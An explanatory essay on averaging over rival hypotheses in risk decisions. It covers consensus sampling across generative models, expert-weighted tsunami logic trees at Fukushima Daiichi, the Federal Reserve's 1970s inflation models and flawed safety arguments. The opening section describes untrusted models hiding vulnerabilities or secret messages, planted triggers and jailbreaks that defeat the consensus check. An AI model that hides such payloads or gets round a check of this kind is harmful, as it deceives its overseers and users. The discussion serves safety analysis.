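Scoring can't catch a flaw that nobody can detect by inspecting the answer. A program may contain a hidden vulnerability, or an image may encode a secret message while looking ordinary. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare how likely several generative models are to produce the same answer. The algorithm needs the number of models k, the number s that one assumes to be safe, and a limit R on the number of attempts:

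1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it generate an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have given this answer.
3. Return the answer with probability (average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).
4. Otherwise start again. After R failed attempts, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If the models would give an ordinary answer with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, the algorithm accepts it with probability 1.5/2, or 75%. If an untrusted model would give a booby-trapped answer with probability 30% and the other two would each give it with probability one in a million, the algorithm accepts it about once in 100,000 times.

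The risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The probability that step 1 produces a given answer is the average of the k models' probabilities for it. Multiplying by the fraction in step 3 cancels this average, so the chance of returning the answer in any one round is the average of its s lowest probabilities. That can't exceed its average probability under any s models, including the s safest. Adding up this chance over all unsafe answers and all R rounds gives the bound. If the two safest models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 10, the total risk is at most ten in a million, whatever the third model does. Picking one of the three at random would carry a risk of about 33% if the third always gave unsafe answers.

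The method doesn't require anyone to know which models are safe or to define what makes an answer unsafe. But s must not exceed the number of safe models, and this limits how far the method protects against dilution. Suppose four of five models would each give a dangerous answer with probability 2%, and the fifth would never give it. With s at 3, the algorithm still accepts the answer 83% of the time, so the safe model has little influence. With s at 1, it always rejects the answer. The guarantee then holds even if only one model is safe, but any single model can also make the algorithm abstain.

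How often the method abstains depends on how much the safe models' answers overlap. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for R = 10. Raising R to 22 lowers this limit to below 10% but more than doubles the bound on risk. For long texts, even two harmless models may overlap very little, because small differences in wording accumulate. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions.

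The authors tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4. The two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. The authors call the experiment a sanity check. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%.

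*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the algorithm abstains too often and that unsafe models can collude by assigning low probabilities to safe answers. Collusion can make safe answers rarer, but the bound on unsafe answers holds however the unsafe models behave. The paper proposes a variant that never abstains and instead chooses among the rejected answers after R rejections. When the models barely overlap, nearly every answer comes from this step, and the variant's bound then gives little information about the risk.

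Consensus sampling, like ensembles of reward models, can fail when its members share a flaw. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger has to put it in more than k − s of the models, which is difficult if separate teams trained them. But Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, already work on many models at once. If all the models respond to such a prompt with the same harmful answer, their agreement makes the algorithm more likely to return it.

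## Tsunami hazard at Fukushima Daiichi

Engineers who estimate the risk of rare natural disasters also average over rival hypotheses, but they get the weights by polling experts. In Japan, civil engineers polled specialists about an earthquake hypothesis that concerned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), separately calculated how high the water would rise if the hypothesis were true. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant.

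### Logic trees

A tsunami hazard curve gives the yearly probability that the water at a certain place will rise above each height. An analyst draws one by assuming where and how often an earthquake will occur, simulating the resulting tsunami and allowing for errors in the simulation. *Probabilistic Tsunami Assessment Method*, a set of lecture slides by Kurita, gives the example of an earthquake that recurs every 100 years and produces waves with a median height of 10 m. Half of the waves are higher than the median, so the yearly chance of water above 10 m is about 1 in 200.

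The chance of water above 15 m depends on how large the simulation's error may be. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Results of the Questionnaire on Logic Tree Weights* (2014) puts the typical error at a factor of about 1.45, based on 11 past tsunamis. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, about 14% of the waves exceed 15 m, giving a yearly chance of about 1 in 730.

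A single hazard curve covers only the chance events under one set of assumptions. Annaka, Satake and colleagues, in *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*, use a logic tree to represent disagreements about the assumptions. The tree splits at each disputed question, with one weighted branch for each answer. Each complete path through the tree is a hypothesis with its own hazard curve, weighted by the product of the branch weights along the path. For each water height, the weighted mean of all the curves gives one yearly probability that the water will exceed it. If water above that height would wreck the plant, this is an averaged harm probability.

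### The 2002 statement

In July 2002, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, published a forecast for the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate sinks beneath northern Japan. *Shareholders Lose TEPCO Derivative Suit on Appeal* (2025), a protest statement by the political party Greens Japan, reports that the forecast gave about a 20% chance that an earthquake of around magnitude 8 would cause a tsunami within 30 years somewhere in a wide area that included the sea off Fukushima.

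The forecast was based on three "tsunami earthquakes", which produce much larger tsunamis than their shaking would suggest. They struck in 1611, 1677 and 1896, none of them off Fukushima. According to court materials published by MEXT (2026), Japan's education and science ministry, the argument for treating the whole trench as one zone was that its structure was similar from north to south and that three such earthquakes had occurred along it in only 400 years.

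Three events in 400 years is an average of one every 133 years. If they strike at random, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20%, which matches the published figure. However, a rate estimated from only three events is uncertain. JSCE gives a range of 68 to 292 years for the average interval, which corresponds to a 30-year probability of 10% to 36%.

About a week after publication, a critic wrote to the chair of the responsible committee. According to MEXT, the critic argued that the 1611 earthquake might have occurred inside a plate rather than at a plate boundary. Excluding it would leave only two tsunami earthquakes and give a 30-year probability of 14%. The critic also asked the committee to state that this forecast was far more uncertain than its earlier ones, and to leave what was unknown as unknown. The chair replied that the committee was aware of the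 problem and would consider how to express the uncertainty.

### What the experts thought of it

JSCE's tsunami committee was developing its logic tree at the time, and it polled its own members and a few outside experts on the weights. The first poll, in the 2004 fiscal year, offered two answers on where large tsunami earthquakes could occur. JSCE's *Draft Logic Tree Weighting Questionnaire* reports the results in three ways:

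| | All experts equally | Seismologists only | Seismologists counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where they had occurred before | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Anywhere along the trench | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The committee used the last column. It had chosen the four-to-one ratio at a June 2004 meeting, according to JSCE's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting of the Tsunami Evaluation Subcommittee* (2004).

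In the 2008 fiscal year, 34 of 39 experts returned a second questionnaire, though not everyone answered every question. This time there were three branches:

- Tsunami earthquakes occur only in the known places (0.40). Those places had something in common: closer to land, the plate boundary did not produce ordinary earthquakes of magnitude 8.
- They can occur anywhere, but the plates slip less in the south (0.35). The north has a wedge of soft sediment that can make a tsunami 50% to 80% larger, and the south doesn't.
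- They can occur anywhere at the size of the 1896 earthquake (0.25). On this view, the sediment matters little.

So the experts gave 60% of the weight to some version of "anywhere", and 25% to the most dangerous one.

Rounding the weights could eliminate less popular hypotheses. JSCE allocated weights in steps of 0.05 using the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to allocate seats in parliament. With two options and 20 steps, an option needs more than 1/21 of the support, about 4.8%, to get any weight. A catastrophic hypothesis with 4% support would therefore disappear from the tree before anyone calculated an average.

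Researchers at TEPCO and elsewhere used this approach to draw hazard curves. *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (Sakai and colleagues, 2006) pointed out that a tsunami could exceed whatever height a plant was designed for. *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis and its Applications* (Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama, 2007) took the weights for rival hypotheses from a questionnaire and gave examples for several sites on the Japanese coast.

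### The height TEPCO designed for

The plant's design height didn't come from a logic tree. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* gives the height in the original licence as 3.122 m, based on a tsunami from Chile. In 2002, TEPCO applied a new JSCE method that specified which earthquakes to assume, and the result was 5.4 to 5.7 m. It then raised some pumps and made buildings more watertight. (All heights are measured from a fixed reference level at the nearby port of Onahama.)

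MEXT records that TEPCO based this calculation on a source closer to land, rather than on an earthquake like those of 1677 or 1896 at the trench off Fukushima. In its chronology, TEPCO explains that there was no model of a tsunami from that part of the trench because none had started there before.

Between April and October 2008, TEPCO made a preliminary calculation that assumed the 2002 statement was correct. It gave a water height of 10.2 m, with water reaching 15.7 m on land, according to *The Giant Tsunami Left out of Damage Assumptions Although It Was Predicted* (Shimazaki, 2017). The ground around the turbine buildings, which housed emergency power equipment, was at 10 m.

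TEPCO asked JSCE to review the earthquake models and took no immediate action on the new figure. According to the seismologist Shimazaki, the company later said, among other reasons, that the calculation rested on unreasonable assumptions and that its numbers might not be reliable enough to justify changing operations. In February 2009, TEPCO updated the design assessment using the established JSCE method, which gave 5.4 to 6.1 m.

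A second warning came from the Jogan tsunami of 869, which had left sediment further inland than usual in parts of north-eastern Japan. TEPCO received a draft paper about the tsunami in 2008, made a trial calculation and later looked for deposits itself. It found none in southern Fukushima Prefecture and again asked JSCE to study the matter.

After the 2011 earthquake, the tsunami overtopped the plant's defences and cut off its AC power. Shimazaki considers the 2008 estimate of 15.7 m almost equal to the actual wave height and concludes that the government's forecast was valid.

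The design method had in effect given zero weight to a tsunami earthquake at the trench off Fukushima, while the experts in JSCE's polls gave it 50% or more. That method was closer to picking one hypothesis and ignoring the others than to diluting a hypothesis in an average.

### The mean and the dangerous branch

The published weights can be used to estimate how much averaging would have diluted the 2002 hypothesis. This example combines the weights from the second poll with illustrative probabilities, because an exact answer would require the plant's own hazard curves.

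Suppose that a quarter of the tsunami earthquakes in the "anywhere" branches strike where they threaten the plant, which is about one every 500 years. Of these, half of the ones as large as the 1896 earthquake send water above 10 m, as do a quarter of the ones with less slip. If tsunami earthquakes occur only in the known places, the yearly chance of water above 10 m is 1 in 100,000.

| Branch | Weight | Yearly chance of water above 10 m |
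|---|---|---|
| Known places only | 0.40 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Anywhere, less slip in the south | 0.35 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Anywhere, at the 1896 size | 0.25 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Weighted mean | | about 1 in 2,300 |

The mean is a little under half the figure for the worst branch. If either form of the statement is true, the yearly chance is about 1 in 1,400, and the mean is 60% of that.

With a safety limit of 1 in 2,000, a regulator would accept the plant based on the mean but reject it based on the worst branch. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the regulator would reject it on either basis.

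Different assumptions would change these figures, but if the worst branch has a weight of 0.25, the mean is at least a quarter of that branch's probability. For the mean to be a much smaller fraction, the branch would need a weight so small that the rounding rule would probably have removed it.

### Means and fractiles

Besides the mean, analysts often report fractiles, which are percentiles of the set of hazard curves. For branches holding 84% of the weight, the probability of flooding is at or below the 84th percentile. Annaka and colleagues showed the mean and the 5th, 16th, 50th, 84th and 95th percentiles. In the example above, the 50th percentile is 1 in 2,000, while the 84th and 95th are both 1 in 1,000, the full probability for the worst branch.

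Engineers disagree about which of these a designer should use. The best argument for the mean is that it counts every branch in proportion to its weight. Suppose a branch with a weight of 4% predicts a flood every 100 years and all the others predict practically none. The mean is then about 1 in 2,500 a year, but the 95th percentile, which seems more cautious, is practically zero because the dangerous branch lies entirely in the top 5%.

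Means are also easier to use in risk calculations. Kurita describes hazard curves as an input for calculating how often a reactor core would be damaged. The mean risks from separate hazards add up to the mean total risk, but their 95th percentiles do not generally add up to the 95th percentile of the total.

Small changes in the weights can also move a fractile a long way. Suppose again that the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 under the first poll's "known places only" answer and 1 in 1,000 under its "anywhere" answer. If all experts count equally, "known places only" has 60% of the weight and the median is 1 in 100,000. If only seismologists count, it has 35% and the median is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher. The mean rises only from about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 1,500. Jumps in a fractile are smaller in a real tree because it has many more branches.

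The first argument for fractiles is that the weights are rough. Nobody can check whether 0.25 was the right weight for the worst branch, and the mean changes with it. But in the second poll's example, the 84th percentile stays at 1 in 1,000 as long as the worst branch has more than 16% of the weight. A regulator can also choose the percentile in advance, as a public decision about how much protection to require when experts disagree.

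In JSCE's questionnaire, each expert could divide the weight between several answers, and a seismologist's answers counted four times as much as anyone else's. The 84th percentile therefore doesn't mean that 84 out of 100 experts considered the risk no higher, even though the questionnaire describes a fractile as the proportion of experts who agree.

The mean and the 84th percentile are both useful, and a hazard study can easily report both. In the example, either one would have exceeded a limit of 1 in 10,000. Reporting more percentiles would not have helped if TEPCO's design calculation used none of the hazard curves.

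### An earthquake outside the tree

The 2011 earthquake differed from the one described in the 2002 statement, which was expected to have a tsunami magnitude of about 8.2. JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Technology for Nuclear Power Plants 2016* (2016) gives the 2011 earthquake a moment magnitude of 9.0 and a source area of about 200 by 500 km. The two scales are not identical, but a difference of 0.8 corresponds to roughly 16 times as much energy.

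No branch of the second poll's tree for tsunami earthquakes at the trench went beyond magnitude 8.6. The questionnaire included giant earthquakes that break several zones at once, like the one off Sumatra in 2004, but only as a topic for comment. JSCE had found no evidence of past tsunamis of this kind around Japan and considered it too early to include them in the hazard calculation. Even JSCE's *Method of Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis* (2011), published after the disaster, contains no source based on the 2011 earthquake, because research on it was still under way.

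The true hypothesis was therefore missing from the tree, so realizability failed. Choosing differently among means, fractiles and the cautious rule could not have fixed this. On this reading, Fukushima is mainly a case of an omitted hypothesis, and the 2002 statement looks good only because a wrong account of the earthquake happened to predict almost the right tsunami height at the plant.

That objection is correct about the earthquake, but a plant needs protection from flooding whatever kind of earthquake causes it. A regulator who applied the cautious rule to the tree's branches would have considered flooding above 10 m, although partly for the wrong reason. Whether the resulting defences would have worked against the larger tsunami is a separate question that later became important in court.

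Hindsight also makes the case look clearer than it was. Even in the worst branch of the example, the chance of water above 10 m in 30 years is only about 3%. If no large tsunami had hit the plant by now, TEPCO's decision to wait for more research might look reasonable, and few people would remember the 2002 statement.

The same questionnaire contained other hypotheses that might have become famous if they had come true. One was that a shallow earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur within the sinking plate off Tokachi and Nemuro, in northern Japan. The experts gave this view a weight of 0.75, although no shallow earthquake within the plate was known there. Anyone looking for ignored warnings after a disaster will find the one that came true and overlook the rest.

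The experts gave their weights before 2011, so hindsight can't explain them. In the second poll, they put more than half of the weight on tsunami earthquakes being possible off Fukushima, and TEPCO already knew what such an earthquake could do to the plant.

### Credible enough to require action?

The courts had to decide whether the 2002 statement obliged the government or TEPCO's executives to act. MEXT records that, in a suit brought in Kyoto, a court held that the economy minister had acted unlawfully by not using his powers to regulate the plant between 2002 and about the end of 2006. The Supreme Court heard four similar suits together in 2022. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) reports that high courts had found against the state in three of them. It says the central questions were whether the statement was reliable and whether the state could have prevented the accident. The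 Supreme Court found for the state by three votes to one.

In January 2024, the Tokyo High Court rejected a claim against the state without settling whether the 2002 statement was credible. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Claim for Damages from the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2024), the court could not establish that the accident would have been avoided if the minister had used his powers, whether or not the statement made a tsunami above the level of the site foreseeable. The court also ruled that the possibility of a repeat of the 869 earthquake had not made such a tsunami foreseeable.

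TEPCO's shareholders sued former executives for the losses the accident had caused the company. On 13 July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen (Courts of Japan, 2022). The Tokyo High Court cancelled the order on 6 June 2025 and dismissed all the claims, in a judgment also published by Courts of Japan. According to Greens Japan, the dispute over whether the executives could have foreseen the tsunami depended on how reliable the 2002 statement was. The party praises the District Court for taking the science seriously and calls the High Court's judgment unjust, but it also reports that the High Court accepted that a nuclear operator has a social duty to prevent accidents on the basis of the latest knowledge.

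Prosecutors' appeals in the criminal case also failed. The charge was that three executives could have foreseen a tsunami above the 10 m ground level and negligently kept the plant running. The Tokyo High Court upheld their acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the final appeals on 5 March 2025. The former chairman had died the previous October, leaving two defendants.

In *The Supreme Court Decision in the TEPCO Nuclear Accident Criminal Case* (2025), Maeda, an emeritus professor of law, considers the outcome consistent with earlier Japanese rulings on negligence. Maeda explains that the courts judged foreseeability in relation to the measure the prosecution demanded, which was shutting down the plant. A forecast may be too uncertain to justify a shutdown but still justify a cheaper measure, such as moving emergency generators to higher ground. Similarly, less evidence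 is needed for a guardrail to trigger another inspection than to stop an agent permanently, provided its threshold accounts for how disruptive the precaution is.

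## The Federal Reserve in the 1970s: a low-weight model that governed policy

TEPCO chose its design height without accounting for a hypothesis that had considerable support among experts. Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, describe the opposite case, in which a central bank bases its policy on a nearly discredited hypothesis because that hypothesis predicts disaster.

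American inflation rose gradually through the 1960s, stayed high but unsteady for the next decade and fell quickly after 1980. In the 1960s, an influential theory held that a country could have lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. By the early 1970s both were rising, and the data supported economists who thought there was no lasting trade-off between the two. Yet the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, took about another decade to bring inflation down.

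### Three models of inflation and unemployment

Economists call the relationship between inflation and unemployment the Phillips curve. Cogley and Sargent use three versions of it, each named after the economists who inspired it:

- In the Samuelson–Solow model, higher inflation can lower unemployment permanently.
- In the Solow–Tobin model, it can do so only for a while, and unemployment then returns to a "natural rate".
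- In the Lucas–Sargent model, only inflation that people did not expect lowers unemployment, so a systematic policy of inflation gains nothing, even for a while.

In the Lucas–Sargent model, which a coauthor of the paper helped develop, zero inflation is always the best policy because inflation does harm and brings no benefit.

The paper gives these models to an imaginary central bank. The bank's loss in any period is the square of unemployment plus the square of the yearly inflation rate, and it discounts future losses by 4% a year. Each quarter from 1960 to 2002, the bank receives the actual figures for inflation and unemployment, re-estimates each model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then picks the policy with the lowest average loss:

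average loss = w_1·L_1 + w_2·L_2 + w_3·L_3

This has the same form as the averaged harm probability, except that each model's predicted loss L_i replaces its probability of harm.

At the end of 1959, the bank gives the Samuelson–Solow model a weight of 98% and the other two 1% each, since nobody had proposed them yet. The Samuelson–Solow weight stays close to 100% through the 1960s, then falls almost to zero within about five years when inflation and unemployment rise together. The Lucas–Sargent weight rises from almost zero in the late 1960s to about 50% by 1973 and almost 100% by 1975. It remains the largest until the early 1980s, when the Solow–Tobin weight reaches the same level.

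A bank that followed the most probable model would have aimed for zero inflation from about 1975, but the imaginary bank's target in the 1970s is often higher than the actual rate. At the end of 1975, it plans to lower inflation from 7.75% to 6.25% over two years, and at the end of 1979 from 9.75% to 6.25%.

### An infinite loss

The bank holds back because, for much of the period, at least one of the two older models implies that unemployment would run out of control if the bank held inflation at zero.

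With the paper's discount rate, the total loss is infinite if a disturbance grows by more than about 0.5% a quarter. In the estimates for the mid-1970s, the fastest growth was about 20% a quarter. At that rate, a one-point rise in unemployment becomes 4.3 points after two years and more than 100 points after six and a half.

The Solow–Tobin model predicted an infinite loss from zero inflation until 1976, and the Samuelson–Solow model did so for most of the time between 1975 and 1985. As long as a model that predicts an infinite loss has any weight above zero, the average loss from zero inflation is infinite too, and the bank will choose almost any other policy. Cogley and Sargent compare this to a rule that plans for the worst case. The most probable model has little influence until the bank finds a policy that avoids a runaway loss in every model.

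For a short time in 1975, both older models predicted an infinite loss, and the bank's chosen inflation rate rose sharply. A few quarters later neither did, and the chosen rate fell almost to zero. It rose again when the Samuelson–Solow model became unstable once more.

Raising the Solow–Tobin model's initial weight from 1% to 20%, 40% or 60% made virtually no difference to the policy for the 1970s. Discounting the future by 20% a year instead of 4% changed the policy only slightly. The losses would have been finite only if the Fed had discounted the future by about 45% a quarter.

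On this account, inflation came down partly because new data changed the older models' predictions. From 1985, neither model implied an infinite loss from zero inflation. By 1992, they predicted that zero inflation would raise unemployment by only a few percentage points.

### Averaging losses and averaging probabilities

A loss doesn't have to be infinite for a low-weight hypothesis to decide the choice. In an invented example, ending inflation is worth $10 billion whichever hypothesis is true. One hypothesis, with a weight of 1%, predicts that it will also cause a slump, and the others predict no slump. The expected gain is $10 billion minus 1% of the cost of the slump:

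| Cost of the slump | Averaged probability of a slump | Expected gain from ending inflation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| $500 billion | 1% | $5 billion |
| $1,000 billion | 1% | 0 |
| $5,000 billion | 1% | −$40 billion |

The choice reverses once the loss from the slump exceeds 100 times the benefit. In general, a hypothesis with weight w that predicts a loss with certainty reverses the choice once that loss exceeds 1/w times the benefit. At a weight of 0.1%, the loss would have to exceed 1,000 times the benefit.

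A guardrail that compares the averaged probability with a threshold gives the same result for all four rows. At a threshold of 2%, it allows the policy even when the slump would cost $5,000 billion, and at 0.5%, it blocks the policy even when the slump would cost only $100 billion. A fixed threshold is right for only one ratio of harm to benefit. For example, a 1% threshold is right when the harm is 100 times the benefit, but too lax when the ratio is higher.

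This partly explains the problem with the engineer's tank. The averaged probability of a burst was 0.91%, just under the guardrail's threshold. If the harm from a burst is more than about 110 times the benefit of filling the tank, averaging the losses would stop her from filling it, even with the same weights.

Averaging finite losses also avoids some of the overcaution of credible-set rules, because a hypothesis's influence still depends on its weight. If the slump would cost $500 billion, a hypothesis with a weight of 3% determines the bank's policy, but one with a weight of 1% does not.

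### What heeding the feared model cost

The imaginary bank's caution was harmful. Inflation averaged 7.4% from 1974 to 1979, which is as bad as 7.4% unemployment in the paper's loss function. Under the Lucas–Sargent model, which had almost all the weight by then, the inflation brought the country no benefit.

The feared prediction also depended on which variable was used to explain the other. Cogley and Sargent estimated the two older models by using unemployment to explain inflation. In the early 1970s, the two moved together less and less, so the estimates implied that unemployment barely affected inflation and that only a long spell of high unemployment could bring inflation down. If one uses inflation to explain unemployment instead, the same weak connection implies that inflation barely affects unemployment, so reducing inflation would raise unemployment very little.

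When the Samuelson–Solow model was estimated the first way, it implied at the end of 1975 that lowering inflation by one point for two years would cost about 58% of a year's GDP. Estimated the second way, it implied a gain of about 1%. The versions that predicted little or no loss from disinflation fitted the data competitively, so a policymaker who looked into why the models disagreed would have had grounds to doubt the forecast of a large loss.

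The bank still had some reason for its fears. The Solow–Tobin model had almost no weight in the late 1970s, but after a recession accompanied the disinflation of the early 1980s, it became about as probable as its rival. Discarding the model in 1975 would have been too hasty.

### Did the Federal Reserve reason like this?

The simulation shows that a central bank with these three models and this loss function would have delayed disinflation. Historical evidence is needed to determine whether the Federal Reserve delayed for the same reason, and several economists think it did not.

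Cogley and Sargent offer evidence that people at the time feared a disaster. In 1978, the economist Arthur Okun estimated that each point of inflation removed by recession would cost about $200 billion in lost production, roughly 10% of GDP. But Okun and his fellow contributors to a 1978 collection considered the older models highly probable. If Federal Reserve officials agreed, they were following a theory they believed, and low weights aren't needed to explain the delay. The simulation shows only that a central bank with much less faith in those models would also have hesitated.

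DiCecio and Nelson (2009), in *The Great Inflation in the United States and the United Kingdom*, argue that policymakers in the 1970s weren't using a Phillips curve. From speeches, testimony and official publications, they conclude that Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, believed that rising costs such as wages could keep inflation going even without loose monetary policy. British officials had long held the same view. On this reading, policymakers let inflation stay high because they didn't think monetary policy alone could stop it, not because they saw it as the lesser evil. Nelson (2005), in *The Great Inflation of the Seventies*, had already proposed this explanation, arguing that it fits both what policymakers said and what happened in other countries. Romer and Romer (2013), in *The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History*, also blame inaction in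 the 1970s on a belief that monetary policy was ineffective.

This criticism is the most damaging because it concerns what the officials believed. The simulation can reproduce a decade of delay even if the officials had different reasons for delaying.

A different test uses the Greenbook, the forecasts prepared for each of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. In *The Great Inflation and the Greenbook*, Carboni and Ellison (2007) estimated a model in which the Fed learns about a single Phillips curve. The model matched inflation well, but the Fed forecasts it implied for changes in unemployment had practically no correlation with those in the Greenbook. When they required the model to fit the Greenbook too, it explained inflation much less well.

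This objection is weaker against the three-model account. The alarming forecasts in that account are for a zero-inflation policy that the bank rejects, and the bank's average unemployment forecast under the policy it chooses is unremarkable. A Greenbook forecast based on the expected policy would therefore not have included the feared depression. Carboni and Ellison's *Learning and the Great Inflation* also lends some support to the general idea, since a model in which policy responds to the bank's uncertainty fitted the period better than one in which it doesn't.

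### A safety argument that may be flawed

A low-weight hypothesis can also dominate the averaged probability itself, if the leading hypothesis makes the harm almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about reports that give a catastrophe a tiny probability. Such a report gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

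P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This is a Bayesian average over two hypotheses, "the argument is sound" and "the argument is flawed".

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

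or just over one in a million. The flawed branch has 0.1% of the weight and accounts for 99.9% of the risk.

A guardrail with any ordinary threshold would allow both a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-a-billion risk. The difference matters because everyone's life is at stake. With the paper's world population figure of 6.5 billion, the report's estimate corresponds to 6.5 expected deaths and the corrected estimate to about 6,500.

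Ord and colleagues apply this to particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk from such matter at less than two in a billion per year for a collider at Brookhaven in New York. Its argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

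The analysis was flawed because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see much the same evidence even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was under one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so the original conclusion held despite the flaw.

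The method's weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it is. In their example, reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million would lower the total chance of catastrophe to about two in a billion. Because of this uncertainty, they want the people running the experiment to argue that the chance is low enough. For the newer Large Hadron Collider, they suppose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%.

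Independent arguments can reduce the chance that a safety case is flawed. A later study of black holes argued that they would decay, that any which didn't decay would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that any which were both stable and neutral would have destroyed certain stars long ago if they were dangerous. The second and third arguments each cover some of the cases in which the one before fails.

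### Far-fetched hypotheses with enormous losses

If a large enough loss can make up for a hypothesis's weight, however small, someone can control a decision by inventing one. Philosophers call an extreme version of this "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens an unimaginable disaster if he doesn't get it.

A simplicity prior doesn't prevent this. Changing the threatened loss from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ adds one digit, or about 3.3 bits, to the hypothesis. That divides its weight by ten but multiplies the loss by 10⁹⁰.

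Ord and colleagues consider a mild form of the objection, that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel. This reply works for the pencil, but not when the far-fetched story is about only one of the options. Infinite losses don't cancel either. If one model predicts an infinite loss from low inflation and another predicts one from high inflation, every policy may have an infinite average loss, and the bank can't rank them. Cogley and Sargent warn that a bank with too many exotic models could be paralysed in this way.

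One remedy is to bound the losses. The infinite loss in the simulation came from extending a straight-line model far beyond anything possible, since unemployment can't exceed 100%. Suppose the feared slump instead raised unemployment from 6% to 25%, about the worst of the Great Depression. With the paper's squared losses, the slump would add 25² − 6² = 589 a year, while inflation of 7.4% would add 7.4², or about 55. If the two lasted equally long, the bank should accept the risk of the slump if its probability is below 55/589, or about 9%. Even if the slump meant 100% unemployment, the break-even probability would be about 0.55%. With any such bound, evidence against the feared model would eventually have lowered its probability enough for the bank to act.

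Unlike unemployment, many losses have no natural limit. A guardrail that capped losses at a billion deaths would count the death of the whole population as no worse than a billion deaths, so it wouldn't favor the smaller disaster. A cap high enough to avoid this might again allow very unlikely hypotheses to determine the decision.

The other remedy is a minimum weight. Cogley and Sargent mention "Occam's window", a proposal by Madigan and Raftery (1994) to exclude any model whose posterior weight is below some cutoff. This would have let the bank disinflate once both feared models had fallen below the cutoff. The bank would still need to update the excluded models, or it would miss a recovery in a model's weight, like the Solow–Tobin model's in the 1980s.

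As with the credible set, the hypotheses that survive a cutoff depend on how finely the analyst divides them. A cutoff of one in 10,000 keeps "the safety argument is flawed", which has a weight of one in 1,000. If the analyst splits that hypothesis into "flawed, but the collider is harmless" and "flawed, and the collider destroys the Earth", the second has a weight of one in a million, and the cutoff removes it.
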